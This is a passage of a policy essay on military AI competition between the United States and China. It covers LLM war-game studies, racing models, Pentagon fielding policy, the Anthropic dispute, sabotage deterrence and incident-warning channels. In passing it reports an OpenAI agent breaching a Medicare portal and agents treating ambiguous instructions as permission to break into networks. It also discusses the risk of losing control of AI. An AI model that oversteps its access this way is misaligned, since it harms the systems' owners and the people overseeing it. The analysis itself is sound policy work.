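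*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with graduate students who were given the same briefings and options in four exercises, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what chance would produce with three to six options per question. Both groups chose harsher actions in the second round, but the students' increase was more moderate. The models justified their choices mostly in the language of stability and cooperation, so a reader who judged the advice by its tone could miss that it had become harsher. The second round compared only 45 decisions, and students may choose differently from generals.

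*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) rightly disclaims any direct equivalence between models and human leaders or states. The simulations cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI adviser would be to recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. But they are good evidence that a model's advice can change with a deadline, the language it reasons in or one extra sentence, and can vary even when nothing changes, because this result recurs across very different designs. Payne stresses that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He worries that they will help choose targets, assess escalation and draft messages to the other side, and unstable advice could do harm in all of these tasks.

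### Language models in real military planning

Much less is public about how militaries use these models. In the United States, the Defense Department wants AI for decision support and scenario planning, and the Air Force has let its personnel experiment with a chatbot, NIPRGPT. Jensen and colleagues warned in 2025 that without tests designed for each task, nobody could reliably predict how such a tool would behave in defence work. If press reports about Claude's role in the Iran campaign are right, language models have since been used closer to combat. Those reports concern the choice of targets in a war the president had already ordered, and do not show a model advising on whether to escalate.

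The best public evidence on China is indirect. The PLA's purchase requests and Major General Zhu's article show interest in such tools, but they don't show that a language model now drafts Chinese war plans.

Militaries will most likely use language models in more modest ways than the simulations suggest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical case in which American officers in Europe give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. It warns that this task depends on judging an adversary's intentions and sometimes on slowing a crisis down. A staff could reduce the risk with little effort by asking the question several times, changing the order of the options, and having officers write down their own view before they see the model's answer.

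A military can also test its own system before a crisis. Jensen and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 benchmark, because a model with particular instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the public version. But American and Chinese officers cannot test each other's systems.

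## How the race itself adds to the risk: rushed fielding and fear of falling behind

Fear of being overtaken may also lead either military to field AI before testing it enough, which makes accidents more likely. If a government fears that a rival who gets ahead will stay ahead, it may use force while it still has a chance of winning. Such a war would be deliberate, and could start even if every AI system worked perfectly.

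### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

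Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Both begin with complete safety. If one team lowers *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. The extra risk matters only if it wins, which happens half the time, so the cut costs it 0.005. It therefore makes the cut, the other team does the same, and they continue until both reach *s* = 0.5. A win is then worth only half as much, and a further cut would gain no more than it cost. With *n* teams, the safety level they settle on is

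*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or 1 if that is lower. Each of the two teams still wins half the time, just as it did at the start, but the chance of disaster has gone from zero to 50 per cent.

The result changes with enmity and with what the teams know. These figures follow from the model's equations for two teams and *µ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
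|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. By that logic, the American lead of about six months that Schmidt estimated in October 2026 is more dangerous than the one or two years he thought it had been.

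The model probably exaggerates the pressure on armed forces. It describes a race with a single prize and a finish line, whereas militaries field thousands of systems and can withdraw a bad one. It also treats safety purely as a delay, although armies test weapons partly to find out whether they work. But its basic mechanism still applies as long as officials think that fielding a system late is worse than fielding a flawed one.

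### "Speed wins"

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, set out his AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. "Speed wins," he wrote, and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding. He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He asked officials to measure how fast projects deployed, how much people used them and how they affected missions, but not how often they failed. One of the seven leading projects, Agent Network, would develop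 AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Thirty days leaves very little time to learn how a new model behaves. The companies' own checks are also getting shorter. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, he writes, companies sometimes held models back for many months. If one added sentence can change a language model's advice, tests of the old version are a poor guide to the new one.

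There is a reasonable case for some of this haste. According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Hegseth's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, maintains that the department has historically used too little AI. Many of the obstacles Hegseth attacked, such as offices that refuse to share data, have little to do with safety. He also wanted troops to try systems in the field and report problems within days, which is a kind of testing. It will quickly expose a fault that appears every week, in translation software for example, but not one that appears only in a crisis with China.

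Hegseth was harsher about testing rules in a speech. He counted them among barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks" and added, "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The 2012 directive on autonomous weapons remains the main American rule on human judgment. Besides senior approval, it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it is department policy, not a statute, so the board could in principle waive parts of it, although Hegseth's memo does not mention it. It is also unclear which systems the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons"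 means.

Pressure to field these weapons grew during the year. In June, President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Some members of Congress want firmer limits. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, though that does not make them law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

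### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which brought him into conflict with Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive three days to accept all lawful uses, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, days after the war with Iran began, Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

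Courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and struck down a designation Hegseth had made under one law. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

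Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which might attack when they should not. Hegseth warned of a different failure, that an "overly constrained" model could shut down during an operation, and the appeals court's majority took his warning seriously. Engineers could test for both faults, but neither ruling settles how often either would occur with Claude. There is also a serious argument that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide which lawful weapons to use.

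The dispute has made it commercially riskier for every other supplier to be cautious, though it does not show that the Pentagon has fielded an unreliable weapon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a competitor considering similar restrictions now has to expect the same treatment. In the racing model's terms, a company that insists on a high *s* risks losing the customer altogether.

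### Chinese rules on fielding

Much less is public about how China decides that a military AI system is ready. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, Chinese diplomats described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the definition excludes almost any drone that can be switched off.

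The PLA's purchase requests set short deadlines, which suggests that it is also in a hurry, though probably to run experiments. But Chinese leaders have their own reason to distrust weapons that act without orders, because the Communist Party insists on controlling the army.

The United States publishes more of its policy than China does, so Chinese planners can read Hegseth's memo while American planners have to guess how careful China is. This is also partly why the evidence for rushed fielding is stronger on the American side.

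### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys things both sides could have shared, so governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explain why they may fail to find one even when each knows how strong the other is. If power is shifting, the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, because nobody could then hold it to the promise.

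Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100. A war now would on average give the declining state 50 per cent of it, and a war in ten years only 20 per cent. Fighting would cost the declining state 10 and the rising state 5, a total of 15. War now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the declining state. In ten years the rising state could expect 80 − 5 = 75 from a war, so it would not settle for less, and the declining state could get at most 25 by negotiating. It does better to fight now. In general, a declining state has this motive when

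fall in its share > total cost of war

which here is 30 > 15. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 45 to 55, since a war now would leave them with 40 and 45. But the rising state would have no reason to respect that split in ten years. It could close the gap only with concessions it cannot easily take back, such as territory or the destruction of weapons that take years to replace.

Leaders rarely know for certain that their state will decline. If the declining state's leader sees a 40 per cent chance of the 30-point fall, the expected fall is 12 points and waiting is better. If a new intelligence estimate persuades the leader that the chance is 60 per cent, the expected fall becomes 18 points and war looks better, even though only the leader's opinion about the future has changed.

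Nuclear weapons greatly weaken this logic. A state with a 50 per cent share cannot lose more than 50 points, so once the total damage from war exceeds 50 points, no decline would justify fighting. A nuclear war would almost certainly do more damage than that. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also doubts that advanced AI would cause a nuclear power's position to collapse. He notes that North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer weapons than the United States, yet its nuclear force makes it very hard to invade. A rival's AI-driven growth would not change that unless it also made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

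There is one encouraging precedent between the two countries. Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have coexisted as nuclear powers ever since.

The preventive motive is more plausible in a limited fight. A Chinese leader who believed American AI would put Taiwan permanently out of reach by 2030 might see a reason to act in 2028, if he thought he could keep the war conventional. The motive is stronger still for sabotage. If an attack on a data centre would do only 2 points of damage to both sides combined, fear of losing 3 points would be enough to justify it.

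### Estimating the American lead

These calculations depend on forecasts of AI progress, which are poor. Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter of the same collection that progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. A model's ability also depends on how much computing power its user gives it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), explains that models can solve many problems by reasoning at length that they fail when they reason briefly. An intelligence agency that tests a rival's public model with little computing power could therefore underestimate what the rival's military does with it.

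Analysts usually express the American lead as a delay. If an American model reaches a certain score on a test in January and a Chinese one matches it in July, the gap is six months. Schmidt's estimate is also a delay, but it was a judgment rather than a test result. Comparing test scores is simple, but it covers only the models that companies choose to release, and a developer can train a model to do well on a popular test. Test scores are also a poor measure of which country's drones keep working when jammed.

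Governments could count computing power instead. Brundage thinks they can estimate roughly how much their rivals have, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres use a lot of electricity. It is harder to tell who controls a data centre in a third country, or whether it is being used to design medicines or weapons.

Neither method measures how well an army uses what it has. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, described officials torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

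Several incentives push estimates upwards. AI companies raise money by promising rapid progress, and an intelligence agency usually gets more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Secrecy makes this worse because planners who cannot see a rival's programme tend to prepare for the worst version of it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about the race matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress.

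Leaders may also overrate how long a lead will last. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from being able to keep out capable state hackers. If China could steal an American model soon after it was finished, China would have less reason to go to war over an American breakthrough, though it would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

Kreps thinks faster and more visible progress would be safer because uncertainty leads to miscalculation. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information made the race more dangerous. Both can be right because they describe different dangers. With better information, a government about to attack out of exaggerated fear could calm down, but the leader in a close race could decide to skip a month of testing.

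### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the temptation to sabotage a rival's AI project into a source of stability. They start with what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, 10,000 copies of a system each work about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, it would produce a decade of progress in a year. The country that did this might gain a monopoly on power or lose control of its AI. They reason that a rival could accept neither outcome and would sabotage the project first. It might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

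*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if every government expects rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none has much to gain from making one. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments spell out how they would escalate and build large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage is also meant to discourage cutting corners on safety. The paper warns that officials in a close race might accept a risk above 10 per cent of losing control of AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million when scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

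The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for world dominance through AI only if a rival would notice the bid in time. Nuclear retaliation can follow an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, when the rival is still guessing what is happening inside a building. If the rival has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a bid and a 70 per cent chance of stopping one it notices, the bid still succeeds about half the time. A government might well accept those odds for world dominance. The rival may also attack a harmless project, because a data centre training a medical model looks much the same from outside as one used for such a bid.

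The line is also hard to define. Companies already use AI to help write the code for the next AI, and they can hand over more of the work each month. No obvious event marks the change from software doing half of a laboratory's research to software doing all of it. Each government would be tempted to define the line so that its own latest project falls just short of it.

Sabotage meant to prevent a war could also start one, because malware in a data centre could look like the start of a larger attack, as could spying software in a missile network. Mueller notes that a country trying to deter such attacks would probably have to threaten more than a like-for-like response. It might also not know whom to punish, because covert sabotage is hard to trace.

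Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme also works only if both sides remain easy to sabotage. Mueller prefers to discourage attacks on AI facilities by combining threats of retaliation and offers such as sharing technology with stronger defences, spare capacity and concealment. These are sensible precautions for each country, but they would make sabotage harder, and a government that buried its data centres would look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance. The scheme is therefore more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do than as a way to keep the peace.

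### The case for an American lead

Many American officials would say that the safest race is one the United States is clearly winning. Suppose Chinese leaders value control of Taiwan at 100 and put their expected losses from a war at 40. On average, they gain from attacking only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If American AI cuts that chance from 50 to 30 per cent, they should not attack. A clear lead also makes it less likely that both sides expect to win, which can easily happen when they are evenly matched.

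This argument fits the preventive-war model better than it may seem to, because in that model a falling share creates the motive to fight early. If China already had a 20 per cent share and expected to keep it, it would have no such motive. The danger comes while the lead is growing, or when Beijing thinks it is about to grow. An established lead could therefore make war less likely, even though trying to build it made war more likely.

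It is uncertain how much American AI superiority would protect Taiwan. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground or, in Taiwan's case, a strait. But he also warns that China could use the same improvements to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Superiority also has limits, as a vast advantage in wealth and weapons has not enabled Washington to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

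"Race" may also be the wrong word for what China is doing. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, two former Pentagon officials, count five separate AI races between the countries, and a country can lead in one and trail in another. China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, not for reaching superhuman AI first. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to follow closely, let American companies pay for the breakthroughs and then apply them better. A government with that strategy would want spies inside American laboratories and would have little reason to destroy the laboratories.

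If that is China's strategy, fear of permanently losing power is a weaker cause of war than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suppose. Rushed fielding, however, requires only one government to believe it is in a race. Hegseth wrote in January that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future".

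## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what they could agree

Neither government has offered to slow its military use of AI. So far they have agreed on a few sentences about human control and a promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. Lonergan treats the 2026 promises as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as hotlines and notifications that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The promises don't restrain either country's AI, and they include no way to check or enforce compliance.

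### Statements up to 2024

China set out its official view of the danger in December 2021, nine months after the NSCAI report, in a position paper for weapons talks at the United Nations in Geneva. Chinese diplomats warned, in a passage Lonergan quotes, that military AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation", escalate conflicts and damage strategic stability. The NSCAI commissioners had listed much the same risks. China also asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, which is what it accuses the United States of doing. It proposed principles but did not give up any particular weapon.

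Officials from the two countries held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. At a conference in Seoul that September, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document that echoed the American promise of human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it.

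Two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrower than the Seoul document because it leaves out the warning systems and planning software that inform the decision. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither leader is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It also does not cover the automated boats and targeting software that the two militaries are buying.

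### The September 2026 agreement

Under Donald Trump, trade officials took over talks with China on AI. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

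Trump and Xi approved the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term. The Chinese text doesn't mention such an agreement. The difference could matter if American officials think the channel covers only advanced models and Chinese officials think it covers any software that learns.

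The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work is separate from the AI channel and would probably be more useful in a clash at sea.

Both governments promised another exchange on AI in November, but Beijing gave few details. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. Asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

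### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that such systems should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

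The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, which also omits military decisions, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi uses "strategic stability" to mean steady relations in general, including on trade and drug control, while nuclear strategists use the term much more narrowly.

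The public evidence for a military agreement is an American minister's description of it in an interview. Xi may well have accepted the military point in private, and a promise to keep all AI under human control would, taken literally, cover weapons. But Beijing can deny having made a military commitment, whereas both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so either could hold the other to its wording. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

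Bessent's own wording leaves large gaps. "Any military decisions" would cover an uncrewed boat that jams another boat's radio, but "major military actions" might not, and an accidental clash would start with small automated exchanges. The word "involved" is also no stricter than "in the loop". In the Taiwan case, people make every decision on software's advice, so both governments would still be complying with the agreement when war began.

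It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no date had been announced two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may count that meeting as the exchange. Neither Xinhua account mentions an AI session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

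### What would trigger a warning

According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The public statements do not define a serious incident, identify who would staff the channel or set out what either side should do after a warning.

The Taiwan case shows how hard it is to define what the channel should cover. If it covers only advanced AI models, Beijing would have to use a military line to report a drone that hit a destroyer under a simple autopilot. But two militaries with thousands of drones would send so many messages about faults in automated equipment that, if the channel covered them all, staff might stop reading them closely.

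The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1971 with an agreement on nuclear accidents. They listed the events that required immediate notice, such as an unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, or signs of interference with missile-warning systems. The list was short, and officials on duty could tell fairly easily whether an event belonged on it. An AI version could start with an uncrewed system that fires without an order and an AI agent that enters the other country's military or electricity networks.

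A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report it. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. If the portal had belonged to China instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had noticed and reported the breach. The channel therefore depends on each country's rules for its companies. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails.

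### Who answers, and how fast

Journalists have compared the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline was a pair of teletype links. Its designers preferred text because leaders could word it carefully and translators could work from it. Staff at both ends were on duty day and night and sent test messages every hour.

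The hotline's most relevant use came in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six Day War. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent. The explanation was worth sending because Kosygin's staff would read it within minutes and pass it to him.

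American leaders have had more trouble reaching Beijing in a crisis. In 1999, a year after the two countries opened a presidential hotline, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries later resumed contact, and in September 2024, when there was no crisis, the American commander in the Pacific spoke by video with the general in charge of China's southern theatre.

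These failures result from how Beijing handles incidents rather than from missing equipment, and a new hotline would not change that. Chinese officers usually cannot discuss an incident with foreigners until the political leadership has settled its position, and the leadership may need time to find out what happened. Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure.

The AI channel may add further delay, because it grew out of trade talks. If the Treasury and the Chinese commerce ministry staff it, a report about a drone would have to go from a PLA unit up through the military to the civilian ministry, then to the Treasury, and then down to the American commander in the Pacific. In the invented example of Chinese launchers preparing to fire, American leaders had at most 34 minutes to decide, so a message that took three hours would be useless to them. It could still help a president who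 deliberated for several days after the destroyer was hit.

### Why the other side should believe it

A government that had ordered the attack on the destroyer could also send a message calling it an accident. Suppose American leaders think it equally likely that the hit was an accident or an attack. Suppose Beijing would send an explanation after 90 per cent of real accidents, and would send a false one after 60 per cent of attacks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the hit was an attack once the message arrives is

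(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

so the message has lowered the figure only from 50 to 40 per cent. Now suppose the two governments have agreed that an explanation must come with something an attacker would rarely want to provide, such as recalling every other drone in the area. If only 10 per cent of attackers would do that, the message is far more convincing.

| How often attackers send a false explanation | Chance of attack after a message | Chance of attack after silence |
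|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

In the first-strike model, a leader with a threshold of 0.3 who regarded a deliberate hit as the start of a larger attack would strike after the message that is easy to fake and wait after the one that is hard to fake. The last column shows a drawback. Once Washington expects an explanation, it will take silence as a sign of guilt, and more so the more reliable it thinks the channel is. If Beijing joins such a channel and then doesn't answer in the next crisis, as in 1999 and 2023, the channel could be worse than none. Regular test messages would help a little by ruling out a broken link.

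Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes' summary, that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so one might still misread a technical event as an attack. They could agree on some responses in advance. For example, a warning about an uncrewed vessel might oblige the sender to withdraw similar vessels for 24 hours and the receiver to keep its own ships a fixed distance away. Each side's radar operators could see whether the other had complied.

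### Why limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles

Unlike a warning channel, a limit on what AI may do would require inspectors. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspection visits a year to the other's bases. Inspectors counted warheads on selected missiles and compared serial numbers with a list. Satellites monitored the silos between visits. Building a hundred extra missiles would have taken either government several years, in factories and on sites that the other side knew about.

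Forbidden software doesn't leave the physical trail that missiles do. Once a laboratory has finished it, a technician can copy it to a thousand boats in an afternoon without changing how they look. Suppose a treaty bars a navy from letting its boats fire without human approval, and 50 of its 1,000 boats carry software that breaks the rule. If inspectors could reliably recognise that software, 20 random inspections would find at least one such boat about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Crews cannot convert a missile into something else at an hour's notice, but they might be able to load approved software before the inspectors arrive. If they managed this in nine cases out of ten, the chance of detection would drop to about 10 per cent.

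A rule about human control is harder still to check, because it concerns what people do rather than what they own. An inspector who sees an officer at a console cannot tell whether the boat may fire on its own once it loses contact with that officer, or whether the officer ever rejects the software's suggestions. Tamper-proof records of the kind the NSCAI wanted to research would help somewhat. If they showed that an officer had approved 300 targets in ten minutes, the human control was plainly nominal. Unlike a missile count, however, these records would also reveal what the software looks for and how it chooses targets, which an enemy could use to defeat it.

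So far, the two governments have chosen the kind of commitment that is hardest to check. Rules about behaviour that each side can see from its own ships and aircraft would be easier to check.

### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The best precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed, blocked and sometimes bumped each other. The two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Naval attachés exchanged complaints, and admirals reviewed them at annual meetings, which continued in most years, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous incidents became less common, although collisions did not end. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

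The agreement needed no inspectors because the captain whose ship was in danger saw every violation. Both navies accepted it partly because it did not restrict how many ships they built or where they sailed.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement would not cover the uncrewed boats in the accidental clash between an American and a Chinese patrol, because it defined a ship as having a crew under naval discipline and aircraft as "manned". China was never a party, but in 2014 it joined the United States and other Pacific countries in a voluntary code for encounters at sea, which advises captains not to aim weapons or targeting radars at other ships. In the clash, the Chinese boat fired because it detected an American targeting radar. If both navies had programmed their boats to follow that rule, the exchange would have stopped at jamming. A receiver on the other boat could also detect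 a breach immediately.

*AI and International Stability*, a CNAS report by Horowitz and the military analyst Paul Scharre, proposes an agreement of this type, updated for autonomous systems, and several other measures. Each proposal would address a different danger, and some would be easier to verify than others.

| Proposal | Danger it would address | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Accidental clashes | Distance, course and radar use |
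| Visible marks on autonomous vessels | Mistaking a machine's action for an order | The mark, but not whether it is true |
| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | Accidental clashes and threats to missile submarines | Movements on the surface, but hardly any underwater |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Losing control of a nuclear weapon | Some tests and bases |
| Openness about how each military tests AI | Rushed fielding | The published rules, but not whether anyone follows them |

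Encounter rules look like the best place to start, because they address a danger that grows with every patrol around Taiwan and would not require either side to reveal its software. Closed areas might do more for nuclear stability if they covered the waters where China keeps its missile submarines. But the United States would give up the chance to hunt submarines there, and it could hardly tell whether Chinese underwater drones were staying out of the American areas closed to them in return.

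Sharing information about testing is a weaker remedy, because it would not stop either military from fielding a system before it had finished testing it. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, though China's public summary did not list that subject, according to EconoTimes. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. If an American laboratory found that AI agents tend to treat an ambiguous instruction as permission to break into a network, telling Chinese engineers would make both countries safer.

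To address the lack of formal nuclear commitments that Perry World House noted, Washington and Beijing could put their 2024 sentence on human control into a binding agreement and extend it to early warning, which the Seoul document already covers. That would address the danger of a president or general secretary acting on an alarm that no person had examined. Neither government could verify the other's compliance, but each would learn more from detailed briefings on who reviews a warning, and at what stage, than from the phrase "human control".

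Hardly any of these proposals cover the software that recommends options to commanders or speeds up targeting. Both militaries keep such tools secret and use them indoors, so neither could see whether the other was violating an agreement to limit them. At most, they could tell each other how much weight their staffs give to the software's advice, and each would have reason to doubt what the other said.

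### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Many American officials doubt that China would keep its word. The NSCAI commissioners used that argument against a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is much weaker against a warning channel or encounter rules, since the United States would give up little by joining and would soon notice if China ignored them. A better objection is that China has a record of leaving calls unanswered and breaking off contact when relations worsen. As recently as July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

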